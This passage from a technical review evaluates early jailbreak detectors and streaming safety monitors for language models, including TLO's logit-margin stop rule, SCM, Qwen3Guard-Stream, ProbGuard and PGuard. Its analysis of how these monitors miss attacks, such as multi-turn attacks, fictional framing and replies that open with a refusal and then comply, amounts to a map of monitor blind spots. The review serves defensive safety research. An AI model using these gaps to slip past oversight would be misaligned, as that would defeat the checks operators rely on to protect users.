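| 2 | 13.0 | 12.0 | +1.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.0 | +0.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 12.0 | +1.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
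| 5 | 14.0 | 12.0 | +2.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 | −1.0 |

Reply A's margin averages +1.5 over the first five tokens and does not cross zero in that span. Reply B's averages −1.0 and crosses zero at step 2. The margin before generation, $S_0$, is positive for both replies, so its sign would not have distinguished them.

The crossing time is more sensitive to a single step than the mean is. If A's margin at step 3 had been −0.1 instead of +0.5, its mean would have fallen only to +1.38, but its crossing time would have been 3. TLO's developers checked whether such brief dips matter by requiring two or three negative steps in a row for a crossing, and the results changed little.

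### Separating successful attacks from failed ones

The main experiment used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Each was tested against GCG, DeepInception and a multi-turn attack. DeepInception is a fixed template that places the request inside layers of fiction. The multi-turn attack uses three messages that make the topic seem normal and a fourth that contains the harmful request. Each of the 12 combinations of model and attack used 60 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, giving 720 replies. Llama Guard 3 rated 285 of them as successful jailbreaks, an attack success rate of 39.6%.

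| Measure | AUROC, successful against failed attacks |
|---|---|
| Pre-generation margin | 0.680 |
| Five-token mean | 0.771 |
| Crossing time | 0.784 |
| Trained classifier with 13 features | 0.826 |
| Refusal keywords (baseline) | 0.748 |

Of the measures that use the reply, only the five-token mean is limited to the first five steps of the reply. A crossing can come at any point in the 64 or so steps recorded for each reply, and the classifier's features include the highest, lowest and average margins over all those steps. The developers tested the classifier, a logistic regression, by cross-validation on the same 12 combinations, so its score does not measure performance on an unseen attack. The gain over the keyword baseline is also modest, and the 95% confidence intervals for crossing time (0.750 to 0.816) and refusal keywords (0.715 to 0.780) overlap.

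Separating successful attacks from failed ones is harder than separating attacks from benign prompts. For their detector, Candogan and colleagues used only successful attacks, with ordinary questions as the negatives, and the two groups formed clearly separate clusters. In TLO's experiment, both groups contain harmful requests, and within each combination both contain the same attack, so the prompts' topic and format are little help in predicting the outcome.

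Pooling the 12 combinations makes even this task look easier than it is. A pooled AUROC compares successes on one model with failures on another, so a score gets some credit for being higher on the models that are easier to jailbreak. The five-token mean does less well within each combination (the number of successes out of 60 is in brackets):

| Model | GCG | DeepInception | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
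| Llama | 0.964 (5) | 0.750 (33) | 0.918 (3) |
| Gemma | 0.693 (20) | 0.719 (23) | 0.696 (11) |
| Mistral | 0.827 (34) | 0.634 (48) | 0.708 (3) |
| Qwen | 0.550 (46) | 0.627 (35) | 0.520 (24) |

The average of these values is 0.717, compared with 0.679 for crossing time. Llama's two highest values are based on only eight successful jailbreaks in total. An operator usually runs one model and faces a mixture of attacks, so the results for each model with all three attacks combined are more informative. In those results, the five-token mean has an AUROC of 0.883 on Llama, 0.683 on Gemma, 0.634 on Mistral and 0.574 on Qwen. It is useful on one of the four models, Llama, and close to chance on Qwen.

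The labels are uncertain too. The pooled AUROC of the five-token mean rose to 0.820 when GPT-4o replaced Llama Guard as the judge, and fell to 0.752 when the HarmBench classifier did. Two of TLO's developers labelled 240 replies by hand, deliberately including many on which the automatic judges disagreed. They classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant, and Llama Guard agreed with them on 102 of the other 132. Some of the margin's apparent errors are probably labelling mistakes by the judge.

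### The early-stop rule

The early-stop rule in TLO halts a reply if $t_{cross} > 5$ and replaces the continuation with a standard refusal. A reply may therefore continue only if its margin has been negative at least once in steps 1 to 5. In the example above, the rule would stop reply A and let reply B continue.

The rule stopped 191 of the 285 successful attacks, a detection rate of 67%, which cut the aggregate attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. The effect varied greatly by attack.

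DeepInception was the easiest attack to stop. The averages published for each model imply that its success rate fell from 80.0% to zero on Mistral, from 38.3% to zero on Gemma, from 58.3% to 5.0% on Qwen, and from 55.0% to 10% or less on Llama.

GCG's success rate fell from 76.7% to 8.3% on Qwen but only from 56.7% to 53.3% on Mistral. The multi-turn attack was unaffected on every model because the margin had turned negative by step 5 in all 41 of its successes. Those 41 replies and the 32 remaining GCG successes on Mistral account for 73 of the 94 attacks that got through.

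The rule can sharply reduce attack success without distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones. For GCG on Qwen, it stopped 41 of 46 successful attacks, but crossing time had an AUROC of only 0.519, close to chance. This AUROC implies that the rule also stopped at least 6 of the 14 failed attacks. The TLO paper presents the rule as a way of probing model behaviour and does not claim it is a complete defence.

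### False alarms on benign requests

TLO has a reported false-alarm rate of 0.0% on plain benign questions. Its rule stops any reply whose margin stays non-negative for five steps, so the margin must have turned negative in all those ordinary answers. A negative margin therefore cannot mean that the model is refusing. The margin is also negative for benign requests in GCG's format, averaging about −0.5 over the reply on Llama and Mistral and −0.6 on Qwen.

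The word lists probably explain this. "Sure" and "Step" are plausible ways to begin a reply but unlikely in the middle of a sentence, so the compliance average can drop once an ordinary answer has begun. Splitting phrases such as "I have to refuse" into tokens also adds common fragments to the refusal list. The rule may therefore partly measure how long a reply keeps looking like the start of a set of instructions.

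The 0.0% figure does not hold for benign requests written in an attack's format. TLO's developers put 60 benign requests into each attack's format for each model, and the rule stopped 46.0% of the replies. For example, someone who uses nested fiction to write a harmless story would run a considerable risk of having the reply cut off. If a service received 900 benign requests in these formats for every 100 successful attacks, the rule would stop about 67 attacks and 414 benign replies, so 86% of its alarms would be false. The rule evidently responds to the prompt's format as well as the attack's outcome.

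A stricter version of the rule also requires the pre-generation margin, $S_0$, to be below 6.3. On average, models leaned more towards compliance before answering the benign requests than before answering the harmful ones, so a high $S_0$ is mild evidence that a request is harmless.

| Model | False alarms, original rule | False alarms, stricter rule | Cut in attack success, original rule | Cut in attack success, stricter rule |
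|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 52.8% | 6.1% | 17.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gemma | 37.8% | 0.0% | 20.0 points | 10.6 points |
| Mistral | 45.6% | 44.4% | 27.8 points | 27.8 points |
| Qwen | 47.8% | 0.0% | 40.6 points | 16.1 points |
| All | 46.0% | 12.6% | 26.5 points | 17.1 points |

The stricter rule works well on Llama. On Mistral it does almost nothing, since even benign requests have an average $S_0$ of only 3.1 to 5.3, already below the threshold. On Qwen, benign requests average more than 12, so the rule lets them all through, but it also misses many more attacks. A single threshold in raw logits evidently does not suit all four models, so an operator would have to set one for each.

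### Dependence on word lists

Logits tend to rise and fall together from step to step, and the averages for the refusal and compliance lists had a correlation of 0.979. Subtracting one average from the other removes most of this shared movement. In a test on 11 of the 12 combinations, the margin averaged over the whole reply had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal list alone and 0.518 for the compliance list alone.

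The choice of words seemed to matter little in a test of five versions of the lists on Llama. With the margin averaged over the reply, every version had an AUROC of at least 0.964, including one with only five entries. However, the test used only 60 prompts and included very few successful attacks, and Llama was the model where the margin worked best.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They counted the first tokens of replies to hazardous questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies. On Qwen3-8B, "I" and "As" (from "As a language model") together opened 94.4% of refusals. They identified refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", so the high shares are partly built into the labels. This problem does not affect the openings of compliant replies, the most common of which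 on Llama were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). TLO's compliance list omits "The" and contains "To" only as part of "To do this".

Epifantsev and colleagues also found that telling Llama to answer with only a letter cut the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05 on multiple-choice questions that it usually refused in open form. A one-letter answer is complete after one token, so a rule that waits five steps would be too late.

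The probability of a single refusal phrase is even harder to interpret. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) models refusals by Llama-3.2-3B using the log-probability of "I can't". This was very low even for requests the model refused, and the fitted cut-offs were between about −26 and −28. Comparing two lists, as TLO does, is therefore more sensible than relying on the absolute probability of one phrase.

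*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses shorter lists of eight words each, which include "I" for refusal and "To" for compliance. It compares them with 16 control vocabularies of the same size, half drawn at random and half also matched on a property of the model's output weights. These controls can show whether an effect depends on the words' meaning or would appear with almost any two lists.

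Word lists learned from data work better on the attack they were learned from, but they transfer poorly to other attacks. The TLO paper selected the words that best separated compliant replies from the rest, then scored finished replies by counting those words. The AUROC was 0.89 to 0.93 when the list and the replies came from the same attack, and 0.53 to 0.73 when they came from different attacks. The learned refusal words included "sleep", "cooking" and "solar" because the group of non-compliant replies also contained answers to benign questions, so the method had partly learned which topics were harmless.

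### Access to the model's logits

Services that sell access to a model often return only the m most likely tokens at each position, and TLO's words are seldom among them. In a simulation on Llama with m = 20, only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens were returned at a typical step. The margin calculated from the returned tokens had almost no correlation with the full margin (between −0.12 and −0.01), and its sign was right only 52% to 58% of the time. Even with m = 200, the correlation was 0.04 for GCG, 0.39 for DeepInception and 0.47 for the multi-turn attack.

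An outside user would therefore need the full logits or a way to query particular tokens. Candogan and colleagues' detector avoids this problem because its features are the top m probabilities, whichever tokens they belong to.

### The mismatch on Qwen

TLO's developers compared the margin with the model's internal state to check whether the margin reflects more than word choice. For each model, they averaged the hidden states at the end of harmful prompts and subtracted the average for benign prompts to get a refusal direction. The margin should be lower when the hidden state is further along this direction, so the two should correlate negatively over the first steps.

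The correlation between the margin and the refusal direction was negative in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. It was between −0.70 and −0.79 on Llama, and weaker but still negative on Mistral and Gemma. On Qwen, it was −0.31 for GCG but +0.33 for the multi-turn attack and +0.17 for DeepInception, so the margin did not match the refusal direction on this model.

TLO's developers attribute this to their fixed word lists. They ranked Qwen's vocabulary by how closely each token matched the compliance side of the refusal direction, and "Sure" came near the middle, which gives their explanation some support. But "Sure" and "Sorry" were also near the middle on Gemma, where the correlation had the expected sign for all three attacks, so the word lists are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

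Qwen's hidden states do contain information about the outcome. A logistic regression on the hidden states from the first five steps predicted success with an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.574 for the five-token mean of the margin. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a related test, in which a safety classifier was trained on the hidden state at the first generated token and then applied to later ones without retraining. The classifier remained predictive on both Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3-8B, but its performance was steadier on Llama and declined at later positions on Qwen.

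Reasoning models may be a harder case. Yang and colleagues found that during prompt processing, the hidden states of reasoning models lie about as far along the refusal direction as those of ordinary chat models, but their position along it drops sharply at the first generated token. TLO's experiments included no reasoning models, and a five-step window that begins with the model's thinking would start at this drop.

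## Training a monitor to judge an unfinished reply

TLO's word lists are fixed, and on Qwen they missed signs of the outcome that a trained classifier found in the hidden states. A streaming monitor is a classifier that scores a reply repeatedly while the model is writing it. It can learn which signs matter from examples, but those examples have to include unfinished replies, and the right label for an unfinished reply is not obvious.

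### Labels for partial text

The easiest method copies the full reply's label onto every token. The table compares it with three alternatives on an invented harmful reply, assuming its first two sentences look harmless on their own.

| Part of the reply | Copied label | SCM | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Continuation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Burglary is a crime." | Harmful | Harmless | Safe | 0.3 |
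| "That said, here is a plan." | Harmful | Harmless | Safe | 0.9 |
| Usable instructions | Harmful | Nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful | Unsafe | 1.0 |
| "Good luck!" | Harmful | Harmless | Unsafe | 1.0 |

Copying a finished reply's label onto its unfinished versions trains a monitor to treat "Burglary is a crime" as harmful text. The SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream labels avoid this, but they mark a reply as harmful only once the instructions begin. Only continuation risk gives a warning at "here is a plan", but it takes the most resources to produce.

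A classifier trained only on complete replies can raise many more false alarms when it judges partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in *From Judgment to Interference*. The classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless replies when it read them whole, and 36.8% when it judged them repeatedly as they grew. A monitor of the same size trained on token labels wrongly flagged 2.3%.

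### The Streaming Content Monitor

The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) is a separate language model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It reads the prompt and the reply so far, and needs no access to the internals of the model it monitors.

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and replies, to train the monitor. A language model first labelled each sentence of each reply as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers then labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and function words such as "of" as harmless. In harmful replies to harmful prompts, this made 32.8% of the words harmful, so copying the whole reply's label to every word would have given the other two thirds a different label. The rule is crude, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because it gives an ordinary noun in a harmful sentence the same label as the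 name of a weapon.

Training uses two scorers. One gives each token a score, and the other gives the whole reply a score, $c_{hol}$, from its last token. A third term in the loss connects them:

$$L_{logic} = -\log\,(1 - c_{hol} + c_{hol}\,c_{max})$$

Here $c_{max}$ is the highest token score in the reply. If the whole-reply score is 0.9 but $c_{max}$ is only 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If $c_{max}$ is 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. The term thus trains the monitor to give at least one token a high score whenever it gives the whole reply a high score. It barely penalizes a high token score in a reply with a low overall score. For example, a whole-reply score of 0.1 and a token score of 0.95 give a loss of only 0.005. The results are consistent with this. Without the term, the 7B monitor's recall on harmful replies fell from 97.2% to 92.4%, while its false alarms did not rise.

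When deployed, SCM drops the whole-reply scorer and stops the reply once a total of k tokens have scored above a threshold. Li and colleagues used validation data to choose k between 1 and 10. A larger k raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

SCM's 7B version had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies) of 97.5%, and it stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average. That is early for a moderation system but late for first-token detection. Harmful replies to harmful prompts in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words, enough for the first steps of a set of instructions.

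### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream is also a separate model that reads text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two small classifiers on top of a Qwen3 model's last hidden state. One classifies the user's prompt, and the other classifies each token of the reply. Both use the guard model's own hidden states, so it can monitor any model whose text it receives. It labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial.

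The developers located the start of the harm in each unsafe training reply in two steps. They first cut the reply after each token and had several language models continue it. A cut point became a candidate if a version of Qwen3Guard that judges full replies rated at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial. A large language model then read only the text before the cut and judged whether it was already unsafe. The developers gave the reply's label to the first token that passed both tests and to every later token, and they labeled all earlier tokens safe.

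The second step corrects for the fact that some models continue almost any text harmfully, which makes harmless tokens look dangerous. But it also means that Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to recognise harm when it appears, not to warn of it in advance. "Sure, here is how to do it" may lead to harm in nearly every continuation and still be labelled safe, because it contains nothing harmful yet. On 813 replies in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence, the monitor's first alarm fell in that sentence nearly 86% of the time.

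The stopping rule requires two consecutive tokens classed as unsafe or controversial. The system also checks the prompt, so an operator can end the exchange before the reply begins.

### ShieldHead

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead reads the protected model's own last-layer hidden states. The model already computes these states when it produces a token, so the monitor needs only a small classifier. According to the paper, this classifier takes less than a millisecond and has about 99% fewer parameters than Llama Guard. Its training combines token-level and sentence-level labels through a technique called "label disambiguation".

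*TrajGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes ShieldHead as scoring tokens and removing high-risk candidates at each step. That would steer the reply away from harm instead of ending it, so ShieldHead may not have a stopping rule like those of the other two. An operator could also use the scores to stop the reply.

### Why one high score is not enough

A monitor that scores every token has many chances to be wrong. *NExT-Guard* (2026), in its comparison of streaming monitors, counts a reply as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag 39% of harmless 500-token replies at least once. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the length of the reply.

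SCM's rule stops a reply after k high-scoring tokens in total, while Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule stops it after two in a row. With a threshold of 0.5 and token scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, a rule that needs one high score stops at token 2, SCM's rule with k = 3 stops at token 6, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule stops at token 7. SCM's count never resets, so scattered errors in a long harmless reply can eventually add up to k, whereas errors trigger Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule only if two are adjacent.

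### ProbGuard's sampled targets

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) is the closest of these systems to first-token detection. It learns to predict continuation risk from the first 5 to 15 steps of a reply. This target resembles branch risk, but with a longer prefix and far fewer samples.

For each target, a model continues a prefix it has produced 16 times, at temperature 1 and for up to 512 tokens each time. A judge rates each full reply, and the target, $\tilde c$, is the share it rates as harmful.

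Suppose the judge rates 4 of the 16 replies as harmful. The target is 4/16 = 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.11. ProbGuard then predicts a risk $\hat c$, and its training loss is

$$L = -\big[\tilde c\,\log \hat c + (1-\tilde c)\,\log(1-\hat c)\big]$$

For this prefix, a prediction of 0.25 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.56. Predictions of 0.60 and 0.02 give losses of 0.81 and 0.99.

The developers compared smaller sampling budgets with 128 continuations per prefix, using ten-token prefixes from Qwen3-8B:

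| Continuations | Typical error (RMSE) | Rank correlation | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 0.856 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.071 | 0.920 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.046 | 0.960 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.988 | 0.8% |

The last column is the share of prefixes whose label changes between safe and unsafe. Sixteen continuations look like a reasonable compromise. The errors shrink as they would if the smaller samples were subsets of the 128, so the error against the true risk is probably slightly larger, about 0.08 for 16 continuations.

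More samples would not correct the judge. ProbGuard's developers trained their own, CalibEval, because commercial models were too slow and expensive for this many replies. On labelled replies from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, it recognised 94.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If those rates hold for the sampled continuations, a prefix with a true risk of c has an expected target of

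$$0.944\,c + 0.058\,(1-c)$$

A prefix that never leads to harm would average 0.058, and one with a true risk of 0.25 would average 0.28. These shifts are small, but the tests of ProbGuard cannot reveal them because the same judge produces the test targets. CalibEval's advantage over general models may also come partly from different definitions of a safe reply. GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of the replies that the dataset labels safe, which suggests that its standard differs from the dataset's.

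### Turning probabilities into an input

ProbGuard is itself a language model, by default Qwen3-8B. It reads the prompt as text, but in place of the reply's tokens it reads the probabilities behind them. At each step it keeps the m = 50 most likely candidates and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It then averages the candidates' embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model), weighted by probability:

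$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar p_{ij}\, e_{ij}$$

Here $\bar p_{ij}$ is the rescaled probability of candidate j at step i, and $e_{ij}$ is its embedding. For example, suppose m = 2 and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.54 and "Sure" 0.36, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. If their embeddings were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the input would be (0.6, 0.4). If the model wrote "I", a monitor that reads text would receive (1, 0), which doesn't reflect the probability of "Sure".

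Models split text into tokens differently, so ProbGuard converts each candidate token back to text, splits it with its own tokenizer and averages the embeddings of the resulting tokens. One monitor can therefore process the output of several model families.

As the paper describes it, the vector also does not mark which candidate the model wrote. If the model draws "Sure" at the last step, the input is the same as if it had drawn "I", although the risks may be very different. The choice affects the input only through the probabilities at the next step.

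### The Brier score and calibration error

A monitor is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies: among prefixes with a predicted risk of 0.3, about 30% of continuations should be harmful. ProbGuard's developers use two measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and target:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\tilde c_i - \hat c_i)^2$$

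For the prefix above, whose target is 0.25, a prediction of 0.6 would contribute a squared error of 0.35² = 0.1225. If the sampling errors in the table are typical, even a monitor that predicted the true risk exactly would score about 0.006 instead of a perfect zero, because the targets are noisy.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into ten equal ranges and compares averages within each:

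$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{N_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{\tilde c}_b - \bar{\hat c}_b\big|$$

$N_b$ is the number of prefixes in range b, and the bars denote averages. Suppose 80 of 100 prefixes have an average prediction of 0.05 and an average target of 0.03, and the other 20 have averages of 0.85 and 0.65. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056. A monitor that predicted the overall average target of 0.154 for every prefix would have an ECE of zero despite being useless, so a low ECE is little evidence of a good monitor unless the Brier score is also low.

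At ten tokens, ProbGuard averaged a Brier score of 0.029 and an ECE of 0.037 over three target models and three datasets. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of 13 alternatives, averaged 0.142 and 0.131. ProbGuard had an advantage in this comparison because none of the alternatives was trained on this target. Its results were also uneven, with an ECE of 0.099 for Llama 3 8B on the S-Eval dataset.

### The ten-token attack test

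Huang, Yao and colleagues also tested whether ProbGuard could stop jailbreaks of Qwen3-8B after ten decoding steps. They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 from HarmBench, each under six attacks: GCG, AdvPrompter, PAIR, COLD-Attack (which optimises for readable text), AdvPrefix (which optimises towards better-chosen target openings) and ECLIPSE (which uses a language model to search for suffixes). GPT-5 judged the replies.

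The first two columns below give the average attack success rate over all six attacks. The last three combine both sets of requests, so each figure is out of 200.

| Monitor | AdvBench | HarmBench | GCG | AdvPrompter | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83% | 37.83% | 42.5% | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| ProbGuard, 8B | 0.83% | 0.67% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6B | 2.83% | 2.83% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
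| Llama Guard 3 | 3.67% | 1.17% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| SCM | 5.00% | 4.33% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| ShieldHead | 7.33% | 5.50% | 3.0% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 16.67% | 2.17% | 16.5% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Every monitor except Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped GCG's gibberish suffixes more often than the fluent prompts of AdvPrompter and PAIR. All three attacks are optimisation-based, so the difference comes from fluency or some other feature of the prompts. For the 8B ProbGuard, the gap is two successes out of 200 against none, which is too small to mean much. The gap is clearer for the 0.6B version, with 13 successes for PAIR and 4 for GCG.

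Each combination of attack and dataset has only 100 prompts. One success in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the paper's claim that ProbGuard limits attack success to at most 1% describes only this sample. Pooling the six attacks gives narrower intervals. On AdvBench, they are roughly 0.3% to 1.9% for ProbGuard (5 successes in 600) and 2.3% to 5.5% for Llama Guard 3 (22 in 600). On HarmBench, the two models' intervals overlap, and YuFeng-XGuard, another guard model, matched ProbGuard's attack success rate of 0.67%. The pooled intervals are still too narrow, because the six attacks reuse the same 100 requests.

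A larger doubt is whether ProbGuard detects harmful replies or mainly harmful requests. It reads the prompt as well as the prefix, and every prompt in this test contains a harmful request. A monitor that ignored the reply and stopped every exchange with a harmful request would have cut attack success to zero. Llama Guard 3 is not designed to forecast how a reply will continue, yet with ten tokens of reply it cut average attack success on AdvBench from 53.83% to 3.67%, probably by relying heavily on the request.

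ProbGuard's Brier score fell only from 0.0174 to 0.0157 as the prefix grew from 5 to 20 tokens. The results don't show whether the first five tokens contain nearly all the useful information or the prompt does. Testing a version that reads only the prompt, or scoring failed and successful attacks separately, would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports neither.

The paper's results also lack a false-alarm rate on benign prompts. The developers set each monitor's threshold to maximise F1 on data from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the monitors in the table may be stopping very different numbers of harmless replies. They also describe ProbGuard's training set as 3,000 harmful examples. Refusals would supply plenty of safe outcomes, but the training set may have included few ordinary questions. The test shows that ProbGuard can stop these attacks, but not how often it would also stop harmless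 replies.

### PGuard and the replies it misses

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does report false alarms. Its monitor, also from Alibaba, reads hidden states from several layers of the protected model, which stays unchanged. The monitor combines these layers at each token using learned weights. The simplest version scores each token from this combination alone, and two others also keep a running summary of earlier tokens. Labelling every token, by hand or automatically, would be expensive, so the training data has labels for segments of text, and the loss applies only at selected positions near the end of each segment. The monitor raises an alarm when the score for any risk category crosses that category's threshold. The operator decides whether to stop the reply, steer it or just record the alarm.

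PGuard raised an alarm within the first 10% of tokens for 86.3% of the unsafe replies it detected, and within the first 20% for 92.3%. These percentages exclude the unsafe replies it missed, so a monitor can improve its figure by missing difficult cases. Suppose that, out of 100 unsafe replies, monitor A detects 50, all of them early, and monitor B detects 90, 60 of them early. A's figure is 100% and B's is 67%, even though B catches more replies both early and overall.

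Estimating this for all unsafe replies requires the recall. In one jailbreak test, a version of PGuard had a recall of 86.36% on replies. Multiplying this by the earlier figure suggests that it would catch about 75% of unsafe replies in their first 10%. This is only an illustration, since the figures come from different tests. The recall is also very uncertain. The published percentages match 19 detections out of 22 unsafe replies, which gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 97%.

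The early alarms may also partly reflect the request. PGuard's hidden states depend on the prompt, and one version starts its running summary from the prompt, before the reply begins. Also, 10% of a 500-token reply is 50 tokens, well beyond the prefixes ProbGuard reads.

Lin and colleagues ran several monitors on replies from two collections of benign text. Alpaca contains simple instructions, and WildChat contains real conversations.

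| Monitor | Alpaca replies flagged | WildChat replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 0.12% | 1.94% |
| PGuard on Qwen3-8B, moving-average version | 0.21% | 4.43% |
| SCM, 7B | 1.48% | 9.06% |

SCM's false-alarm rate of 9.06% on WildChat is about four times its rate on its own test data. Its F1 fell from 0.973 on FineHarm to 0.590 on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Results on data from the same source as the training set seem to be a poor guide to performance on real conversations. Some of the WildChat replies counted as false alarms may really have been unsafe, but even a 2% rate could be too high for a busy service.

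PGuard's developers warn that deep role-play and fictional framing might leave too little trace in the hidden states for the monitor to detect. They tested only fixed sets of jailbreaks, not attackers who adapt to the monitor over several turns.

### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

Anthropic uses output monitoring in production. Its Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, learn from a written set of rules called the "constitution". According to Lin and colleagues, one classifier checks the user's input, and a value head monitors the output. A value head is a small layer that turns a model's hidden state into a single number, so it can update the score after every token.

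*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which works in two stages. Small probes use the protected model's internal states to flag suspicious traffic. A larger "exchange classifier" then examines each flagged reply together with the conversation that led to it. This context matters when a reply seems harmless without the question.

The probes use sliding-window mean logit smoothing, which averages the scores of the most recent tokens. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd token but delays the alarm. On the eight scores in the earlier example, a four-token window would trigger an alarm only at token 8, when high scores have begun to outweigh low ones. Smoothing therefore suits harm that builds up over a passage better than a decision that must be made within five tokens.

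In a similar arrangement, a slower model, YuFeng-XGuard, examined only the replies that PGuard flagged. On Alpaca, PGuard flagged 0.215% of replies, and YuFeng-XGuard cleared most of those, cutting the share blocked to 0.056%. On the jailbreak test, adding the second stage raised precision for replies from 95% to 100%, but recall stayed at 86.36%. The second stage cannot raise recall because it never receives the attacks that the first stage misses.

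### Text, probabilities or hidden states

ProbGuard compares the three kinds of input directly. It trains on Qwen3-8B output with the same targets each time, then tests on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Each cell gives the Brier score, then the ECE.

| Input | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the tokens | 0.0159, 0.0179 | 0.0286, 0.0409 | 0.0055, 0.0058 |
| Top 50 probabilities | 0.0141, 0.0249 | 0.0227, 0.0275 | 0.0043, 0.0070 |
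| Hidden states | 0.0886, 0.0290 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The version of ProbGuard that reads probabilities had a lower Brier score than the version that reads text on all three models, but a higher ECE on two of them. These differences are small compared with the gap between either version and Qwen3Guard-Stream, whose Brier score on Qwen3-8B was 0.1151. Most of ProbGuard's advantage therefore seems to come from what it learned to predict, not from reading probabilities. A developer with access only to the text could still get most of the benefit by training on sampled targets.

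The poor result for hidden states is less informative because the paper describes that version as a probe, usually a very small classifier, while the other two use a full language model. PGuard's results show that hidden states can support a competitive monitor when the classifier is better designed. Their lasting disadvantage is that they are specific to one model, so PGuard needs new layer selection and training for each model it protects, even within the same family.

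When a monitor has to follow the whole reply, reading hidden states adds less to the serving cost than running a second large model as a guard. Lin and colleagues found that a second model raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the unguarded model, whereas one version of PGuard raised it by 3.6%. A monitor that runs only once, after ten tokens, avoids most of the added cost. The 8B version of ProbGuard took 36.4 seconds to process 1,000 prefixes, and the 0.6B version took 12.8 seconds. But a single early check cannot catch harm that begins late in a reply.

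## Attacks that leave little sign in the first tokens

An early detector has little evidence to use in four situations: the model opens its reply the same way whether it refuses or complies, the reply starts harmlessly and turns harmful later, the harmful meaning is in code, or the attacker spreads the request over several turns. These situations produce different errors, which an overall detection rate can hide.

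### The same opening for refusal and compliance

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) measures how often a refusal and a jailbroken reply begin with the same word. The paper's method, LOCA, looks for the smallest set of changes to a model's internal state that would turn a successful jailbreak into a refusal. It checks only the first output token to save computation, so it cannot work when the two replies begin with the same token.

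They used 10,800 attacks from 35 methods and classified the replies with the HarmBench classifier. For each model, they kept the pairs in which the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded, then compared the first words of the two replies, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The words matched in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) on Llama-3.1-8B and 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) on Gemma-2-2B.

Matches were rare for most attack methods but very common for a few. If nine equally frequent methods had a match rate of 2% and a tenth had 82%, the average would be 10%, but a detector that relied on the first word would be nearly useless against the tenth. In test results, such a detector's misses would be concentrated in a few attack families.

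Kumar and Ahuja describe two such cases, in which both the refusal and the jailbroken reply begin with "I". One jailbroken reply starts with a refusal and then answers the request anyway. In the other, the "I" is a section number, and the harmful text follows harmless verse. TLO's early-stop rule lets a reply continue if its margin turns negative at any point in the first five steps. It would probably let through the reply that starts with a refusal, though this is inferred from the rule and is not a test result.

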